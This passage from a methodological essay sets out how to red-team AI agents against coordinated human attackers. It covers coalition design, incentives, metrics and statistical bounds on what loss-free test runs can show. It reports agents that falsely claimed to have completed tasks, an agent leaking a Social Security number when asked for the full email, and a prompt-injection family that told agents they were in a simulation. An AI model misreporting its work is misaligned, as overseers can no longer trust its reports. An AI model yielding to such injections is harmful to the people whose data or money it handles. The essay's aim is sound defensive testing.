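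*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing a group. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break agents that had email accounts, lasting memory and access to shared chat servers. The researchers could build on what others had done to the same agents. They found at least ten significant security breaches. One agent refused to reveal a Social Security number from an email, then disclosed it when the same person asked for the whole email. But the study aimed to show that weaknesses existed, not to estimate how often they occurred, and it had no comparison group of people working separately.

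Other sources also suggest that group attacks are a gap in current practice. *Reality Check* (2025) describes red-teaming as often taking the form of challenges for individual testers. *Organization Matters* (2025) notes that researchers have not fully examined how red-teamers work with subject experts, users and automated tools in workplaces. In the automated tests in *X-AgentRed* (2026), a language model attacked four agents in a simulation with 30 online services and 914 tools, but each configuration ran only once, so the results don't show how much luck mattered.

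### Specifying the opponents

Suppose a company wants to test an agent that buys used laptops. In each deal, three sellers chat with the agent, and it chooses one offer. Two sellers could agree to ask absurd prices so that the third's high price looks reasonable. Sellers could also search for the agent's weaknesses together by sharing notes between deals about which stories it believes.

The tester should keep the number of sellers at three and vary how many belong to the coalition, with the others selling honestly. Otherwise, a larger coalition would also mean more sellers, and the test would mix the two effects. The tester should also put one copy of the agent among several people, because the Diplomacy tests of one exploiter against six copies didn't show how an agent copes with a group.

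To separate the two kinds of coordination, the tester can run four versions with different people in each.

| | No shared notes between deals | Shared notes between deals |
|---|---|---|
| No messages between sellers during a deal | Separate attackers | Coordination in search |
| Messages between sellers during a deal | Coordination in play | Both kinds |

None of the human studies described so far ran all four versions, so this part of the design is inference.

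A fair comparison also has to give teams and individuals the same total effort. If one person has a 20% chance of finding an exploit in a day, three people working separately have a 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49% chance that at least one will. A team of three that succeeds 49% of the time has gained nothing from talking. The tester should compare each team with three people working separately, and count those three as successful if any of them finds an exploit.

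Testers should give participants at least as much time and access as real attackers would have. If people can talk to the deployed agent every day for months, a one-hour session is too short. Testers should also tell participants which party is the agent, since people can't target an agent they don't recognise. How much more participants should be told depends on the threat. One set of teams might see only the agent's replies, while another gets transcripts of past deals or a copy of the agent to practise on. KataGo's attackers could practise on a copy, which made their search much easier.

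How a group is paid determines what it will try. Teams that keep their profits will look for ways to overcharge the agent, while teams paid for the agent's losses may also sabotage deals even when they lose money by doing so. A test should include both kinds of team if the agent could face both. If team members are meant to search for weaknesses together, each should earn the same reward for any member's discovery, so that nobody has a reason to keep it secret.

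The written instructions need the same care. Feffer and colleagues adapted instructions from five real exercises into 45 versions and had a language model make 22,500 attacks with them. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples and less often when they explicitly defined harm. Other differences between the five originals could explain part of this, and the attackers weren't people. But the finding is a good reason to give every group the same instructions and publish them with the results.

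### Specifying the agent

A test also needs a precise description of its target. For a language-model agent, that includes the model version, instructions, tools and memory. The agents Shapira and colleagues studied could rewrite their own instruction files, so an agent's behaviour could change even though its model stayed fixed. The researchers also upgraded the agents' software during the two weeks, so early and late attempts targeted somewhat different systems.

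For the laptop agent, the tester could start by giving each team a separate copy and resetting its memory after every deal. This would show what people can exploit in a fixed agent. Next, the tester would let each copy keep its memory, to see whether repeated contact makes it easier or harder to exploit. Finally, all the teams would deal with one shared copy. If it lost more than the separate copies, one team's messages might be making it easier for others to exploit, as may have happened in the newsroom shop.

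If the company plans to update the agent during use, it should also test the update process. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) points out that attackers keep learning about a fixed defence, which does not adapt to them. Two fixed defences lowered one adaptive attack's success rate only from 50% to 39.9% and 35.2%. Updating could reduce this imbalance, but it also gives a group the chance to teach the agent something false. The test should therefore record each update and what caused it.

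### A sequence of tests

Teams first practise on one fixed setup, with the same agent, laptops and honest sellers each time. The main support for this step comes from Jaderberg and colleagues, whose testers won consistently after six hours on one map but not when the map kept changing.

A test that runs until teams stop finding exploits may never end. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, successful attacks on each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts and showed no sign of running out. Testers should set a time limit in advance and recognize that the test can't show what teams would have found with more time.

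Next, the tester varies the setup to see which tactics still work. It makes sense to change one thing at a time, starting with the laptops, then the honest sellers, then the agent's instructions, though no study here establishes the best order. Some tactics carry over well. The competition produced a family of 63 nearly identical attacks that told agents they were in a simulated environment with a control panel. Attacks from this family worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

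Testers then recruit fresh teams and give half of them a one-page description of the best tactic. The other half get the same practice time without it. The difference in their success rates measures how much the description helped. This comparison is also an inference, but past cases show why it is needed. The ring attack in Go spread to other players, while few Dota 2 teams seem to have copied the split-pushing plan. Tseng and colleagues report that a human expert could also reproduce several of the later attacks on the defended Go programs.

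Even a few people who invent attacks could supply them to a large group. In the competition, four participants each contributed a family of attacks that worked across several scenarios and models. Text attacks may be especially easy to spread, because other people can paste them.

Learned adversaries search for attacks while the human teams practise, and some of these adversaries should control several sellers at once. *OpenART* (2026), which tested 15 agents with five models each, found that coordinated changes to several parts of an agent's surroundings worked better than changes to any single part with the same attack budget. One program made all the changes, so the result doesn't show how well several people would coordinate them.

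A weak adversary can make an agent look safe. When Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo and an adversary in turn, three of the intermediate KataGo versions seemed to resist their adversaries fairly well. But the final adversary beat every version, and the researchers concluded that the earlier adversaries had got stuck during training. Testers should therefore train several adversaries from different starting points and with different settings.

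Human attackers are still worth including in these tests. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which included a contest for human attackers with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes, reports that people consistently outperformed automated methods in evaluations of leading models. Automated attackers may have caught up since then. Testers can compare the two and then share each one's discoveries with the other, since a person may see how to generalise an attack that a program found by trial and error.

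After the developer repairs the agent, testers have to search for weaknesses again. Replaying old attacks shows whether the repair stops them, but it is weak evidence that the agent will resist new ones, as the failed repairs in Go showed. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) measured the difference for a set of defences on one small model. The best fixed attack against each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the best adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time.

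The new search should include experienced teams, who can look for variants of what worked before, and fresh teams, who are less likely to keep returning to the same idea. Similarly, in Go, the blocked-recapture trick came from an adversary that restarted from an early stage of training, before it had specialised in rings. The tester should also keep some teams' findings from the developer until the final round, so that the repair can't be fitted to those attacks.

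### What to measure

The best team's success rate is the closest measure of what a capable group could do, but choosing that team by its results tends to overstate its rate. Suppose 30 teams each have a 10% chance of winning any game. If each plays ten games, there is about an 89% chance that at least one team will win three or more, which would make its success rate look at least three times as high as it is. The best team should therefore play ten new games, scored separately. If it wins all ten, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 69% to 100%.

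An average over all teams can hide a few disastrous results. Andam and colleagues found that a simulated robot that sometimes failed catastrophically had a better mean and median result than one that never did. They recommend reporting the worst result or the average over the worst few per cent of attackers. With 30 teams, it would be useful to report the average success rate of the top three alongside the best team's rate.

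The time a team takes to find its first exploit measures how hard the search is, but the calculation must include teams that find nothing. Suppose ten teams each have 20 hours, and four of them find an exploit after 3, 6, 11 and 17 hours. Those four average about 9 hours, which makes the agent look easier to exploit than it was. All ten teams together spent 37 + 6 × 20 = 157 hours searching for a first exploit, and four found one, which is about one for every 39 team-hours.

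The number of attempts matters as well as the hours spent, because the share of successful tasks doesn't show how much effort attackers made. In *IH-Challenge* (2026), 127 paid red-teamers attacked a model before and after training designed to harden it. The share of tasks on which they succeeded fell from 36.2% to 11.7%, while the average number of attempts per task rose from 33 to 52. The success rate per attempt therefore fell proportionally more, from 1.5% to 0.4%.

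Repeatability is the chance that an exploit works again when the same team tries it on a fresh copy of the agent. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks, many failed on the same model they had originally worked on, though attacks on the Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time. An attack that works half the time is still dangerous if the team can retry without penalty, because the chance of at least one success in five independent tries is 97%. The attack is less dangerous if the agent stops dealing with a seller after one suspicious attempt.

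To measure how an exploit could spread, testers can use the fresh-team experiment to see how easily people learn it and rerun it on other agents to see where else it works. Attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while none of the attacks found on Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. A company should therefore try attacks found on stronger models as well as those found on its own. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) also found that attacks transferred between models and warned that different systems could fail together.

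Finally, the tester should report the agent's loss, the coalition's total gain and the gain per member for each coalition size. The agent's loss and the gain per member can move in opposite directions, as they did in Guts. For the laptop agent, the three figures would also show whether a coalition profits from the agent or only causes damage.

### What 300 games without a loss can show

Suppose the laptop agent gets through 300 deals without losing money to an attack. If the deals are independent and each has the same probability p of a loss, the chance of seeing no losses is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

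p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

A handy approximation is 3 divided by the number of games.

If 30 teams play ten games each, the 300 games are not 300 independent trials, because teams that know an exploit may win every game while the rest lose every game. In that case, the test has only 30 chances to include a capable team. If no team wins, the 95% upper bound on the share of such teams is 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 10%.

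If 5% of teams can always beat the agent, a test with 30 randomly chosen teams has a 21% chance of including none of them, however many games each team plays. If the agent instead had an independent 5% chance of losing each game, it would get through 300 games without a loss in only about one in five million tests.

| How the tester interprets no losses in 300 games | What the result bounds | 95% upper bound |
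|---|---|---|
| 300 independent games | Share of games the agent would lose | 1.0% |
| 30 separate teams, where a capable team always wins | Share of teams that are capable | 9.5% |
| 30 separate teams, where a capable team wins 5% of its games | Share of teams that are capable | 24% |
| One group of 30 teams that share everything they learn | Share of such groups that are capable | 95% |

The third bound is higher because a team that wins only 5% of its games has a 60% chance of winning none of its ten. The last row is a problem for any test of coordination in search. If all 30 teams share notes, the tester has observed just one group and has almost no evidence about how other groups would do. To bound the share of capable groups below 10%, the tester would need about 30 groups that don't share notes with one another. If the agent never loses, the tester also can't tell which row is closest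 to the truth, because the results contain no information about how much teams differ.

These bounds apply only to teams like those in the test. Volunteers from a company's own staff may not resemble the people most motivated to exploit its agent. A few skilled participants disproportionately influenced the competition's results, so a random sample of 30 ordinary teams could easily miss attackers like them.

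The bounds also don't apply to a team with more time. Suppose each game takes an hour, so that the 30 teams spend 300 hours without finding an exploit. If the chance of finding one were the same for every team and every hour, it would be below about 1% an hour at 95% confidence. A similar team with 100 hours could still have up to a 63% chance of finding one. That figure would be too low if the hourly chance rises with practice, as it may.

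### Objections

Many real tasks, unlike games, have no clear score. Testers can often list specific harmful events in advance instead, such as paying twice the market price or revealing another seller's offer. In most scenarios in the prompt-injection competition, a program checked whether the agent had taken a particular harmful action, and a language model judged whether the agent's reply concealed it. Testers should check what happened rather than rely on the agent's account, because Shapira and colleagues found several cases in which an agent reported that it had completed a task when it hadn't. Some harms will be missing from any list, so an open-ended exercise like theirs is a good way to prepare for a more structured test.

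Operators can also detect attackers and ban them, as Lyft said it could do with its drivers, so a test without this defence may overstate the danger. But a ban comes after at least some of the damage, and other people still know the method. Banning accounts also doesn't stop people who don't need one, such as those who put traffic cones on driverless cars. The tester can run the agent with its normal monitoring and record how much it loses before anyone intervenes, how quickly attackers return under new names and how many honest users the operator bans by mistake.

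The results from *IH-Challenge* suggest that repairs can help a lot, but their value depends on how quickly people find the next weakness. If the developer needs 14 days to repair an exploit and attackers need two days to find another, the agent is exposed for 14 of every 16 days, or 88% of the time. If a repair takes one day, it is exposed for a third of the time. These figures assume that attackers start a new search after each repair and find only one exploit at a time. Testers can estimate how long attackers need by restarting the search after a repair, but not by replaying old attacks.

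Finally, the worst cases are sometimes too rare to justify the expense. The split-pushing plan against OpenAI Five, for example, required exceptional skill. An exploit that new teams can't copy and that does the agent little harm may not need urgent repair.

A failure's rarity in ordinary use is poor evidence of safety when people can repeat whatever works. Claude Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5% of attempts in the competition, yet participants still found successful attacks in 13 of 37 scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues caution that attackers in the competition knew more than most real ones would, so these figures don't predict how often attacks will succeed in practice. A company can make a better estimate for its own agent from the loss per success, how often the exploit works and how many people can use it. If an exploit costs the laptop buyer $200, works half the time and is usable by 1,000 sellers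 who each try it once, the expected loss is $100,000, even if only one team in the test discovered it.
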